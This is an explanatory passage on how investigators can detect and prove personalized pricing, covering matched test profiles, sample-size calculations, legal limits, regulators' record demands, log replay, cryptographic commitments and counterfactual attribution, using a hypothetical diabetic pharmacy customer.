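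The expected loss in dollars is the probability of a price difference multiplied by its average size. When flight prices differed by chance, the estimated gap was $5.31, which at a probability of 8.3% gives the 44 cents in the table. For hotels, 2.3% of $3.73 is about nine cents. For the older-looking profile at the ticket agency, the most likely loss was $6.19, about 2% of an average fare. The appendix gives a larger expected loss, $8.76, for one profile at one airline.

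Sellers treated the same browsing history very differently. Price differences appeared at 25 of the 34 flight sellers and 134 of the 427 hotel sellers. Another ticket agency did nearly the opposite of the first, giving the control worse prices than the other profiles. The control usually got the best prices across the flight market but often got poor ones from hotel sellers. At one hotel agency, it had a 59% chance of seeing a higher price than the profile that did best. A private browsing window therefore does not guarantee a lower price.

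#### Why the claim is about behaviour

Two of the profiles were meant to look like older customers. At the ticket agency, one had a 97% chance of seeing a higher fare than the control, and the other had a 44% chance. If the agency had recognized both as older customers and was charging for age, their results should have been much closer. The two lists of websites may have led the agency to different guesses, or the agency may not have guessed age.

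Karan and colleagues therefore claim only that the profiles behaved differently and that this difference changed the price. They assume that trackers saw the visits, which is reasonable because earlier research had found trackers on almost all websites, and they don't need to know what anyone concluded from those visits. Their evidence supports claims 1 to 3 but not claim 4. They also say that the study can't establish discrimination against older people, whether deliberate or by effect. Proving deliberate discrimination would require evidence that the seller took the profile for an older person, and proving a discriminatory effect would require the browsing histories of real older people.

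#### How strong is the evidence?

A randomized price test doesn't explain the results well, because every profile started each day with no cookies. A site that stored test groups in cookies would have reassigned the profiles daily, so chance differences between them should have evened out over 58 or 116 days.

The figure for chance differences is less secure. Karan and colleagues did not run two identical controls, so 8.3% is an estimate from the model. It is also oddly high for a background rate, since prices differed for any reason in only 4.5% of all flight comparisons. The millions of comparisons are weaker evidence than they sound, because nine profiles form 36 pairs, so a single ticket can produce 36 comparisons that are not independent. The exact probabilities deserve some caution. The better evidence is that, on average over the whole period, some profiles did much worse than others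 with the same seller.

They repeated the test on the website of Macy's, an American department store, and found minimal price differences, though the site used 50 trackers. None of the profiles were logged in, they all came from one location, and the test wouldn't have detected a coupon sent by email.

### What later tests add

Airlines deny personalizing fares. *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that Chris Sununu, the head of their American trade group, told a House hearing in June that he would support a ban "100%". Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2020 that there was no hard evidence of airlines personalizing fares. The Kayak results are some evidence against the denial, since several of the sellers with price differences were airlines, but the researchers kept the sellers anonymous and the flight data is from 2021. In November, Blick's *Billets d'avion*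 (2026) reported a Dutch study that found that searching for the same flight repeatedly doesn't raise its price. This contradicts the popular belief that it does, but not the Kayak study, which varied the websites each customer had visited rather than the number of searches.

Much of the newest work with constructed profiles studies the content people see rather than the prices they pay. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X in November 2024. Older tests used scripts that clicked by fixed rules, which made the accounts predictable. In this study, an AI model played each of 14 invented people, reading posts and deciding what to like or whom to follow. The researchers gave all the accounts for each invented person the same instructions and changed only the age,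 gender or location that X could see. This separates the effect of a stated trait from the effect of behaviour, which the Kayak lists could not do.

On average, changing the stated trait made almost no difference to what X showed. But among individual personas, significant effects were about twice as common as chance would produce, and they went in different directions. Prices could also vary this way. If a diabetes label raised the price for well-off customers and lowered it for poor ones, averaging the two groups could hide both effects. Investigators should therefore build several kinds of customer and decide in advance to examine each kind separately. Testing a stated trait separately from purchases is of limited help in Paul's case, though, because he never told the pharmacy about an illness and his purchases are the only signal.

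When investigators can give a constructed profile directly to the software, they don't have to worry about whether it will recognize the profile. Researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University gave 13 AI models fictional users' financial and job details and asked for travel recommendations, as part of 325,000 experiments. One model, Claude Opus 4.8, recommended flights that cost $198 more on average to wealthy users than to low-income users, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). This is steering, since the airlines' fares were the same for everybody, but the customer still ends up paying more because of inferred wealth. Recent investigations of prices themselves have mostly relied on real people. Consumer Reports (2026), for example, had volunteers in 17 states compare Uber and Lyft quotes for the same trips.

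### How many pairs are enough?

The number of pairs depends on how large the surcharge is compared with the noise. A standard approximation is

n = 7.85 × σ²/Δ²

where n is the number of pairs, Δ is the average price gap that the investigator wants to be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair, which measures how much that difference varies from pair to pair. The 7.85 is roughly (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size Δ if there is one.

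She can estimate σ from her twin controls before the main test begins. Suppose it is eight dollars, a lot for a 30-dollar meter but possible if the shop is testing prices at random. She wants to detect a five-dollar surcharge, slightly less than Paul's. The formula gives 7.85 × 64/25 = 20.1, so she needs 21 pairs.

That assumes perfect recognition. Suppose the pharmacy's software flags only 60% of the test profiles as diabetic, and wrongly flags 5% of the controls. The average test profile then pays 0.60 × 5 = $3.00 extra and the average control pays 0.05 × 5 = $0.25 extra, so the visible gap is $2.75. The number of pairs rises to 7.85 × 64/2.75² = 66.4, or 67. Because the gap enters the formula squared, poor recognition quickly makes a test impractical:

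| Test profiles flagged | Controls flagged | Visible gap | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $5.00 | 21 |
| 90% | 5% | $4.25 | 28 |
| 60% | 5% | $2.75 | 67 |
| 30% | 5% | $1.25 | 322 |
| 10% | 5% | $0.25 | about 8,000 |

It is often better to spend money on making profiles more convincing than on adding more of them. If each account's grocery history costs $120, 67 pairs cost 134 × $120 = $16,080. If spending $240 on each account raised recognition from 60% to 90%, the tester would need only 28 pairs, which would cost 56 × $240 = $13,440.

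If she knows the recognition rates, she can also calculate the five-dollar surcharge that each flagged customer pays by dividing the visible gap by the difference between the two rates (2.75/0.55). Auditors of advertising face a similar problem because they often have to guess the traits of the people who saw an ad. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) examines how errors in those guesses distort the result.

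#### Testing 20 products

An investigator who doesn't know which prices the pharmacy changes may test 20 products at once. Like testing 20 traits, this makes false alarms more likely. If the products behave independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by 20 and accept a result only if chance would produce it less than 0.25% of the time. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 3.02, the 7.85 becomes about 14.9, and the number of pairs needed rises from 67 to about 127.

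Iqbal and colleagues used a slightly less strict version of this correction for their nine profiles. An investigator can avoid the correction by naming the glucose meter as her main test beforehand and treating the other 19 products as leads to follow up.

#### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that every pair is independent, which isn't true when accounts are reused. If the software didn't flag an account on Monday, it probably won't on Tuesday, so a second check adds little. Suppose she builds ten pairs and checks each one seven times. If the results within a pair have a correlation of 0.5, the 70 checks give only as much information as 70/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 17.5 independent pairs. Demand-based pricing can also link the results of different pairs if the same demand affects all their prices.

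The jump from 21 to 67 pairs also assumes that σ stays at eight dollars, but imperfect recognition adds some noise because some test profiles pay the surcharge and others don't. If the flags are independent, the extra variance is 25 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 7.2, which raises the total variance from 64 to 71.2. She would then need 74 pairs instead of 67, or 141 for 20 products. For very small samples, the exact calculation adds about two more pairs. It is sensible to build more accounts than the formula requires, partly because shops sometimes close accounts that look suspicious.

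### When the test finds no difference

Datta and colleagues are careful to claim only the effects they find. An experiment can show that a seller's prices respond to a profile, but it can't prove that they never do. It can still put an upper limit on the size of the effect if the investigator knows how well the profile was recognized.

Suppose 67 pairs produce an average gap of zero. The margin of error is 1.96 × 8/√67, or about $1.90 either way. At recognition rates of 60% and 5%, that rules out a surcharge of more than about 1.90/0.55 = $3.50 on each flagged customer, so Paul's extra $6 would be very unlikely. With only 21 pairs, the limit rises to about $6.20, so a gap of zero would not rule out a $6 surcharge. If the investigator doesn't know whether the pharmacy recognized any of her profiles, the result sets no limit on the surcharge.

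The best-known null result in Europe comes from the European Commission (2018), which sent mystery shoppers to websites in several countries. They found no evidence of consistent and systematic personalized pricing, though the share of sites that personalized which products they showed or their order ranged from 42% in Germany to 79% in Poland. The pricing result makes it unlikely that crude personalized pricing was widespread at the time. It is weaker evidence against personalized pricing by shops that change only one price in fifty, or that personalize only for customers with long histories.

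A seller may also recognize the investigator. In 2017 The New York Times reported that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify city officials who were trying to catch its drivers, and had shown them a fake version of the app. Uber employees had gone to electronics shops to look up the device numbers of the cheapest phones, because officials tended to buy those for their stings. An investigator who gives 134 test customers the same $20 phone risks being recognized in the same way. Datta and colleagues ran all their browsers from one internet address, and acknowledged that Google might have noticed this and stopped varying the ads.

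### Legal limits on fake customers

Most shops' terms of service forbid accounts under false names. In the United States, researchers feared that breaking such terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, two members of the team that compared real shoppers with blank browsers, challenged the act because they wanted to test recruitment websites for discrimination with fake job-seeker profiles. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that violating a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act.

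The case is one trial court's reading of one criminal statute, and Morosini and colleagues go too far in citing it as permission for researchers to break platforms' terms. A shop can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. In 2022 a federal judge found that the data firm hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because hiQ's contractors had used fake accounts. Besides citing the case, Morosini's team worked with a law clinic, got clearance from its university's ethics board and made sure that its accounts never posted anything.

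Other laws limit what an investigator can put in the profile. It is a crime to forge a prescription to make a customer look diabetic, use a real person's identity without permission, or lie to a bank to get a credit card. Parr created a company because he knew he couldn't get a second social security number. The investigator should pay in full for any order she places.

A 2017 EU regulation requires member states to give their consumer authorities the power to make test purchases, under a cover identity if necessary. A researcher or journalist who finds a price gap with a few dozen profiles can therefore give the test design to one of these authorities, which can repeat the test with less risk of a lawsuit.

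## Obtaining the seller's records and checking them

A consumer authority that repeats a successful test will still see only prices. An investigator needs the pharmacy's own records to find out why Paul's price was 36 dollars, or whether the pharmacy recognized any of the test profiles. She may need legal powers to get some of these records, while Paul can request others himself. She also has to check the records, because they come from the company she suspects.

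### What to ask for

The most useful record is the pricing log, which lists the inputs, model version, random assignments and output behind each price. Paul's line might contain his account number, the product, "segment 14", a response score of 0.72, "model 8.3", "test group B" and the price. The investigator needs other records to interpret this line, starting with a definition of segment 14.

| Record | What it can establish | Claims it serves |
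|---|---|---|
| Pricing log, including coupons and fees | What the seller offered each customer, and from which inputs | 1, 2, 3 |
| Random-test assignments | Whether chance explains the gap | 2 |
| Input list and data sources | Which personal data the model uses | 3 |
| Inferred scores and segments, with definitions | Whether the seller guessed at an illness | 4 |
| Old model versions and training records | How the model responded to an input at the time | 3, 4 |
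| Experiment reports | Which customers the seller expected to pay more, and why | 3, 4 |
| Supplier contracts | Who holds the other records, and what each firm may do with the data | 3, 5 |
| Marketing promises to clients | What the supplier says its tool can infer | 4, weakly |
| Customer notices and consent records | What customers knew and agreed to | 5 |

A supplier's promise that it can spot chronic illness proves little about Paul, since many clients may never have used the feature. An experiment report would be good evidence of claim 4 if the pharmacy's analysts wrote in it that buyers of sugar-free food are mostly diabetic and seldom switch shops, and recommended charging them more.

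Most of this list appears in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, which the agency sent to suppliers of pricing tools in 2024. The FTC asked for every data field, who provided it, how long the company kept it and what the tool did when the field was empty. An investigator would learn from that last answer what price the software gives a test profile with no broker data. The agency also asked how the tools set prices for individuals or sorted them, how often suppliers retrained their models, and for all studies of the effects on prices and targeted customers.

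The FTC defined pricing to include coupons and special offers, so suppliers couldn't leave out promotions by arguing that they weren't prices. An investigator should copy that definition and also ask for pricing logs, which the FTC did not request. Without them, the FTC could learn how a tool worked but not what any shopper had paid.

A company can also miss relevant records by searching its files for the wrong words. If the pharmacy's lawyers search its emails for "diabetes", they won't find messages that mention only "segment 14". In 2024 the FTC required companies to disclose their search terms and how many documents contained each one, and to provide random samples of the documents they had excluded.

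Before any of this, the investigator should write to the company and ask it to preserve its logs and old models, because some systems routinely overwrite both. American courts can penalise a company that loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit, but a penalty won't recover the inputs used to set Paul's price.

### When a supplier calculates the price

The pharmacy may have only some of these records. Suppose it sends Paul's account number and recent purchases to a software supplier, which returns a price of 36 dollars. The pharmacy has the purchases and the price, but the model and the score are with the supplier, which may not know Paul's name or whether he later received a coupon. If a broker supplied the "Diabetes Interest" label, only the broker may know where it came from. The investigator has to match the three sets of records, usually by a transaction number or the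 exact time.

A client may have no way to check its supplier's work. In a lawsuit by Houston teachers over software that scored their performance, a federal judge noted in 2017 that the supplier, SAS, had refused to reveal its algorithms even to the school district that relied on the scores.

A shop may not control the prices shown under its own name. Retail Insight Network reports that Target says it doesn't control its prices on Instacart. Target's records would show the public price that Instacart copied, but only Instacart's records would explain the margin it added.

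The FTC's 2024 order covered information in the recipient's "possession, custody, or control". Within 14 days, each company had to list the questions it couldn't fully answer and name whoever held the missing information. Supplier contracts are worth requesting early because they can also help identify who holds the relevant records. If the pharmacy's contract entitles it to the supplier's logs, an American court may treat those logs as under the pharmacy's control and order it to produce them.

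### The FTC's orders to nine companies

The FTC's orders of 28 October 2026 went to Delta, United, JetBlue, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. *FTC Orders 9 Companies to Explain Personalized Pricing* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the commissioners approved them 2–0 and quotes the agency's complaint that it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from its study of suppliers. The FTC is now questioning the sellers themselves about their prices. It is also examining whether ride and delivery companies base workers' pay on data such as their phone usage or the offers they have accepted.

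James reports that all nine companies must document the inputs, tools and procedures behind their prices, while Bot Mutiny reports that only the ride and delivery companies must. It is unclear which is correct. If Bot Mutiny is, the FTC could learn much less about Walmart and Target, the two companies most like Paul's pharmacy, than about Uber.

Durbin (2026) reports in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* that several companies have already denied personalizing prices. Walmart's chief executive said that it doesn't use income, shopping history or willingness to pay to set prices. Delta said it has never used a fare product that targets customers with individualized offers based on personal data. Target said it doesn't use personal information "to raise prices" for customers, which would still allow it to give discounts to only some of them. These statements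 are useful because they are specific enough to test. In 2024 the FTC also required a company official to swear to the answers, and a false answer under oath is much more serious than a misleading press statement.

The orders rest on Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. The FTC can't use a study to order refunds or stop a practice. Under the 2024 order, the agency could report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymously. It has set no public timetable for its new findings.

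To decide whether a particular company broke the law, the FTC can instead send a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers and testimony. According to TechSpot, which cites Reuters, the agency sent one to Instacart's owner about its pricing tool, Eversight. If the FTC then sues, it can ask a judge to order changes. The companies' answers to the October orders could give the FTC a reason to open more investigations of this kind.

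### State investigators and private lawsuits

California had already begun its own inquiry, which its Attorney General announced on 27 January (*On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing*, 2026). The state wrote to businesses with a large online presence in the retail, grocery and hotel sectors. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), it asked how they use shopping and browsing history, location, demographics and "inferential data" to set prices. It also asked about pricing experiments and compliance with civil rights laws (JD Supra, *California's Newest Surveillance Pricing Probe*).

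The question about inferences bears directly on claim 4, but the attorney general may not need to prove it. California's privacy law lets companies use personal data only for purposes compatible with the reasons they collected it. A pharmacy that collected Paul's purchases to deliver his orders could break that rule by using them to set his price, whatever it inferred about him. If a company doesn't answer a letter, the attorney general can issue a subpoena.

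A customer who sues in an American federal court can use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Paul's lawyer could request the pharmacy's pricing log, subpoena its supplier and question a witness who speaks for the company. A company usually has 30 days to respond to a document request, though disputes often take much longer. In July 2025 a federal judge in California ordered Workday, a hiring-software supplier accused of discrimination, to identify the employers that had switched on certain AI features. Paul's lawyer could similarly use the supplier's records to find its other pharmacy customers.

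Discovery normally begins only after a judge decides that the complaint is plausible. Supporting the complaint is one of the best uses of an outside test, since evidence that the pharmacy charged six matched test profiles more than their controls is much harder to dismiss than Paul's suspicion. A judge can also refuse requests that cost too much for what the case is worth, so a six-dollar claim may have to be brought on behalf of many customers. Most of continental Europe has no discovery procedure this broad.

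Sellers often object that their algorithms are trade secrets. American courts usually handle this with a protective order that lets only the lawyers and their experts see the material. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, considers secrecy one of the main obstacles to holding companies accountable for algorithms and recommends relying more on whistleblowers. She cites Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking his nondisclosure agreements when he revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles. Since 2016, US law has protected employees who confidentially give a trade secret to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but this doesn't cover giving the pricing model to a journalist.

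### What customers can request themselves

In the EU and the UK, Paul can ask the pharmacy for a copy of his personal data, free of charge and without a lawyer. The pharmacy normally has one month to reply, and must say where it got the data if not from him. In C-154/21 (2023), the Court of Justice held that people can learn the actual recipients of their data, not just categories such as "business partners", so Paul could find out which pricing supplier to pursue. In C-307/22 (2023), a patient wanted his dental records because he suspected the dentist of a mistake. The Court held that he didn't have to give a reason, so people can request their data to prepare a lawsuit.

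In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting that freedom by letting companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data, so an investigator has to check the current text of the law.

The pharmacy might also argue that its segments and scores aren't Paul's personal data. Li cites rulings in which the Court read personal data narrowly, including one that excluded the legal analysis in an immigrant's file. He also lists *Nowak* (2017) among them, but that ruling helps Paul because the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. A score of 0.72 attached to Paul's account is similarly an assessment of Paul.

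Americans have to rely on state law. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a consumer's right to know covers the inferences a business has generated about her, even if it derived them from data she couldn't request. The business doesn't have to reveal the algorithm that produced them.

#### When the company owes an explanation

Paul can see from a copy of the data that he is in segment 14, but not how that affected his price. The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the Court of Justice explained what this means in C-203/22 (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how the firm had reached its assessment, it resisted, partly by citing trade secrets.

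The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For Paul, the company would state the counterfactual price, which is the 30 euros he would have seen without the sugar-free food. If true, that statement would prove claim 3.

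The Court held that trade secrets don't automatically defeat the request. A company that relies on them has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't require that the secret always come first. An authority could therefore examine the whole pricing model and give Paul only the part that concerns him.

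Paul's six euros probably aren't a significant enough effect to trigger this duty. The sum in the Austrian case was small too, but the woman lost the contract, whereas Paul got his meter. He can still get a copy of his data.

### Pooling many customers' records

One customer's file has limited value because it contains nothing about other customers, but people can combine their files. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns of Oxford University and colleagues analysed records of more than 1.5 million trips from 258 British Uber drivers who had obtained their own data from the company.

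The researchers compared trips before and after Uber introduced what it calls dynamic pricing in Britain in 2023. An algorithm then set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay more independently of each other. Adjusted for inflation, drivers' average hourly earnings before costs fell from just over £22 to just over £19. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it kept more than half. Drivers also spent more time waiting, and their pay became less predictable. Uber said it didn't recognise the figures.

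The study is good evidence that these drivers earned less, but weaker evidence that the algorithm was the only cause, because other things changed over the same period, such as the number of drivers competing for trips. The 258 drivers were also volunteers, who may have been unhappier than most. The files contained the results of Uber's pricing but not the inputs to its model, so the researchers couldn't establish whether Uber had used personal data to set each driver's pay.

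Pooling records would help Paul's case even more. Suppose 50 customers with diabetes and 50 without it request their files, and the pharmacy's software flags 80% of ill customers and 5% of healthy ones, as in the earlier example. About 40 of the first group would be in segment 14, and two or three of the second. Whatever the pharmacy called the segment, a split that lopsided would show that it carried information about diabetes. The comparison would work because the customers know who has diabetes, which the pharmacy's database doesn't record.

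Pooling also helps to expose false explanations. Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan, in *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (2020), compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away for a bad reason and invents an acceptable one. A single customer can't detect the lie. If the pharmacy told Paul that he paid more because of where he lived, his neighbours' files could prove that false.

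### Replaying the log

Once the investigator has the pricing log and the old models, she can feed the logged inputs for each price into the model version named in the log and check whether it produces the logged price. She then compares the logged price with screenshots that customers took at the time. She should not tell the company which screenshots she has until it hands over the log.

Even a modest number of screenshots makes tampering risky. If the company altered a fraction *f* of the lines at random, the chance that *n* random screenshots miss every altered line is

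(1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the lines were altered, there would be about a 4.9% chance (0.95⁵⁹) that 59 screenshots included none of them. If 1% were altered, she would need about 300 screenshots for the same confidence. But a company that wanted to hide a health surcharge would alter the lines of the customers who paid it, so 300 screenshots from healthy customers might include no altered lines. She should collect as many as she can from people with diabetes.

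Some mismatches have innocent causes. The replay will fail if the log leaves out a random test assignment, or if the company stored Paul's current purchase history instead of his history when he saw the price. The investigator should therefore check which prices fail to match. If three out of 100 fail and all three were shown to diabetic customers, she needs an explanation for each.

A perfect match doesn't prove that the inputs mean what the company says they do. The pharmacy could label a diabetes flag "basket type 3", or hand over a different model that gives nearly the same prices using rules that look more acceptable. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues did something similar in *Fairwashing* (2019), building simple, fair-looking rules that closely imitated the decisions of an unfair model. To guard against this, the investigator can ask for the training data and computer code, and check their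 dates against the company's emails and backups.

She can also look up her own test profiles in the log. In the earlier example, the pharmacy's software flagged 60% of the test profiles and 5% of the controls, and she saw an average gap of $2.75. If the log contains those flags and a five-dollar surcharge, the log and her test support each other. If it contains no flags, either the log is incomplete or something else moved the price. If her test found no gap, she can use the log to check whether the software had recognized any of her profiles. An automated system may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

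### Fixing the records in advance

All these checks happen after the company knows it is under suspicion. A cryptographic commitment fixes the contents of the records earlier. Each night, the pharmacy would run its log and model through a hash function such as the widely used SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, 256 bits long. Changing one digit of one price produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file that produces the same string. The pharmacy would send the string to a regulator, who would learn nothing about the prices from it. If an investigator later demands the records, she can recalculate the string and compare it with the one the regulator holds.

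The pharmacy can also prove that Paul's line is in the log without revealing anyone else's. It hashes each line, then hashes the results in pairs, round after round, until a single string remains. A log of a million lines takes about 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. To check his line, Paul needs only one 32-byte string from each round, or 640 bytes, which would fit in an email receipt.

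Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using commitments in this way in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), to show that an organisation fixed its procedure before applying it. Commitments are easy to produce, but they don't make the records true. If the pharmacy leaves the diabetes flag out of its log every night, it will commit to false records. A company also has little reason to start making commitments unless a law, a settlement or a client requires it, and commitments made now won't help with prices Paul has already paid.

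### Proving fairness without revealing the model

A company that has committed to a model can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The pharmacy might use one to prove that its model's average prices for two groups differ by less than a dollar, while keeping the model private.

In one common method, the company converts the calculation into an equation between two polynomials that are identical only if every step was correct. Two different polynomials of degree one million or less can agree at no more than a million points. The checker picks a random point from, say, 2¹²⁸ possibilities and asks the company for the values there. The chance that a false calculation passes is at most a million divided by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³³. The company's earlier commitment stops it from changing the polynomials after it learns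 the point, and extra random numbers keep its answers from revealing the model.

These proofs used to take too much computation for all but tiny models, because the company had to prove every prediction for every customer in a test set. Tianyu Zhang and colleagues avoided this in *FairZK* (2025) by calculating an upper limit on the gap between groups from the model's internal numbers and summary data about the groups. They generated a proof for a neural network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, whereas earlier systems could handle only hundreds or thousands of parameters. However, the limit may be well above the true gap, so the proof may not show that a fair model is fair. Engineers would also have to adapt the method to pricing software, since the researchers tested it on models that sort people into categories.

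A proof about a model doesn't show that the shop uses that model. Olive Franzese and colleagues address this in *OATH* (2024) by having a service commit to its answers as it gives them, so that an auditor can check them in bulk afterwards. This check would still not cover a coupon that the pharmacy sends from a separate system.

The choice of fairness measure is a more serious weakness. In the earlier equal-price example, the pharmacy quoted each group one price of 45 dollars and one of 90, and still charged the most desperate diabetic customer the most that customer would pay. It could give a valid proof that the two groups' average prices were identical. To prove anything about diabetic customers, it would also need to know who they are. If it used its own diabetes flag to define the groups, the proof would compare customers it believes are ill with customers it believes are healthy, and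 the ill customers it missed would count as healthy.

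## Tracing one price to one model decision

Suppose the pharmacy has handed over its complete records, including its old models and the log line behind Paul's 36-dollar price. The investigator can now ask whether the software would have shown Paul a lower price without data on his diabetes or the purchases that hint at it. The price it would have shown him without that data is his counterfactual price, which she has to calculate because nobody ever saw it.

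### Choosing the counterfactual

"Without the diabetes" can mean at least four things, and each can give a different price:

- She can change the purchases, by putting ordinary biscuits in Paul's record in place of the sugar-free ones and running the software again.
- She can switch off the guess, by deleting "diabetes: likely" and leaving the purchases alone. If the software also uses the purchases directly, the price may hardly move.
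- She can imagine that Paul isn't ill. He would then have shopped differently, perhaps for years, and no log contains the purchases he would have made.
- She can imagine a pharmacy that never used such signals. It would have trained a different model and might charge everyone 31 dollars. Compared with that, Paul overpaid by five dollars, not six, and Ruth has been getting a dollar off.

A formal version of this question is *counterfactual fairness*, which *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* describes as asking whether a decision would change if a person's sensitive trait were different and other factors stayed the same. Taken literally, this test cannot detect discrimination through proxies. The pharmacy's software has no field for diabetes, so if Paul's purchases stay the same, his price does too. The test also misses the case in which Paul is healthy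 and shopping for his mother, because the pharmacy acted on a guess about his health.

Changing the purchases is usually the best choice, because they are the data the software used and the investigator can change them without speculating about Paul's life. If she deletes them, the software may treat Paul as a new customer and offer him an introductory price of 27 dollars, which would make the surcharge look like nine dollars. It is fairer to replace them with ordinary food of the same value, bought on the same dates.

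### Replaying a chain of models

Several models may have contributed to Paul's price. Suppose one program uses his purchases to put him in segment 14. Model 8.3 then combines the segment with his other data to produce a response score of 0.72, and a pricing rule charges 36 dollars to anyone who scores above 0.70 and 30 dollars to everyone else.

The investigator replaces the sugar-free food in Paul's data with ordinary food and runs model 8.3 again. His score falls to 0.71 and the price stays at 36 dollars. But she left him in segment 14, which the first program had assigned him based on the sugar-free food. When she starts again from the first program, he moves to another segment, his score falls to 0.64 and his price to 30 dollars. To get the right answer, she has to rerun every step that used the food data, including any that a supplier runs.

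Retraining, random tests and human decisions make this harder:

- If the pharmacy retrains its model every week, she needs version 8.3 itself and the customer data as it stood that day.
- If the pharmacy was testing prices at random, she has to give Paul the same random assignment in both runs. Otherwise a change in his price may be due to chance. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* assumes that a given set of inputs always produces the same price, which is true of a randomised system only if the random assignment is one of the inputs.
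- If a manager has capped the price of meters at 36 dollars, the software may have suggested 39 for Paul and would have suggested 36 without the sugar-free food. The food added three dollars to the suggestion and nothing to the price he saw. If the manager had instead looked at Paul's price and approved it personally, no replay could establish what she would have done with a different suggestion.

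With a complete log, an investigator can therefore say what this software would have charged Paul that day if his purchases had been different. That is strong evidence for claim 3, that personal data caused the price difference, but it doesn't prove claim 4, that the data affected the price by revealing the disease.

In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case about the ten-euro phone contract, an Austrian court appointed an expert to decide what the credit agency should disclose so that the customer's automated score could be checked. The expert asked for the customer's data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. Those ranges matter for the same reason as the 0.70 cut-off in the example, where a tiny change can move the price by six dollars and a large one can leave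 it unchanged. The expert also asked for a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's, to check that the explanation was accurate.

The agency had told the woman that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting". The Austrian court noted that this information suggested she was creditworthy, while the actual profile had found the opposite. The Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain any such difference. The pharmacy could similarly give Paul a counterfactual price that is correct for some model, but not for the one that set his price.

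### When removing one input misleads

Suppose the software adds six dollars if a customer has bought sugar-free food or diabetic socks. Paul has bought both. The investigator replaces the food, and the price stays at 36 dollars because the socks still trigger the increase. She restores the food and replaces the socks, and the price still doesn't change. If she stopped there, she would conclude that neither purchase mattered. When she replaces both, the price falls to 30 dollars.

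The Shapley value is a popular way to divide responsibility in such cases. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. When it is applied to a price, the inputs are the players. The calculation starts with no information about Paul, adds his inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the price. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the price over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

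Paul's two purchases, the food and the socks, can be added in two orders. In either order, the first purchase raises the price from 30 to 36 dollars and the second adds nothing. Each purchase therefore has a Shapley value of (6 + 0)/2 = 3 dollars, and the two values add up to the whole surcharge.

For *n* inputs, the value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than *i*, *s* is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the price the software sets using only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half, so the formula gives the same three dollars.

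Shapley values avoid the mistake of concluding that neither purchase mattered. But no change to Paul's record would have lowered his price by three dollars, so his lawyer shouldn't present the figure as what the food cost him. The same figure can also describe a very different rule, under which the software adds six dollars only if a customer has bought both products:

| | Either purchase is enough | Both purchases needed |
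|---|---|---|
| Price with neither | $30 | $30 |
| Price with one of them | $36 | $30 |
| Price with both | $36 | $36 |
| Effect of removing one from Paul's record | None | Price falls by $6 |
| Effect of removing both | Price falls by $6 | Price falls by $6 |
| Shapley value of each | $3 | $3 |

Under the second rule, but not the first, Paul could have avoided the surcharge by buying his socks elsewhere. An investigator who has only the Shapley values can't tell which rule the pharmacy used.

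Removing all the disease signals together is a better test of whether they affected the price. She should choose them before she looks at the prices, for instance by finding which purchases are much more common among volunteers with diabetes. As with the test profiles, she needs a control, so she should do a second run that replaces the same number of unrelated purchases, in case Paul's price falls merely because the software knows less about him. She could try every combination of 20 signals, which is about a million, but not every combination of several hundred inputs.

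### Correlated inputs

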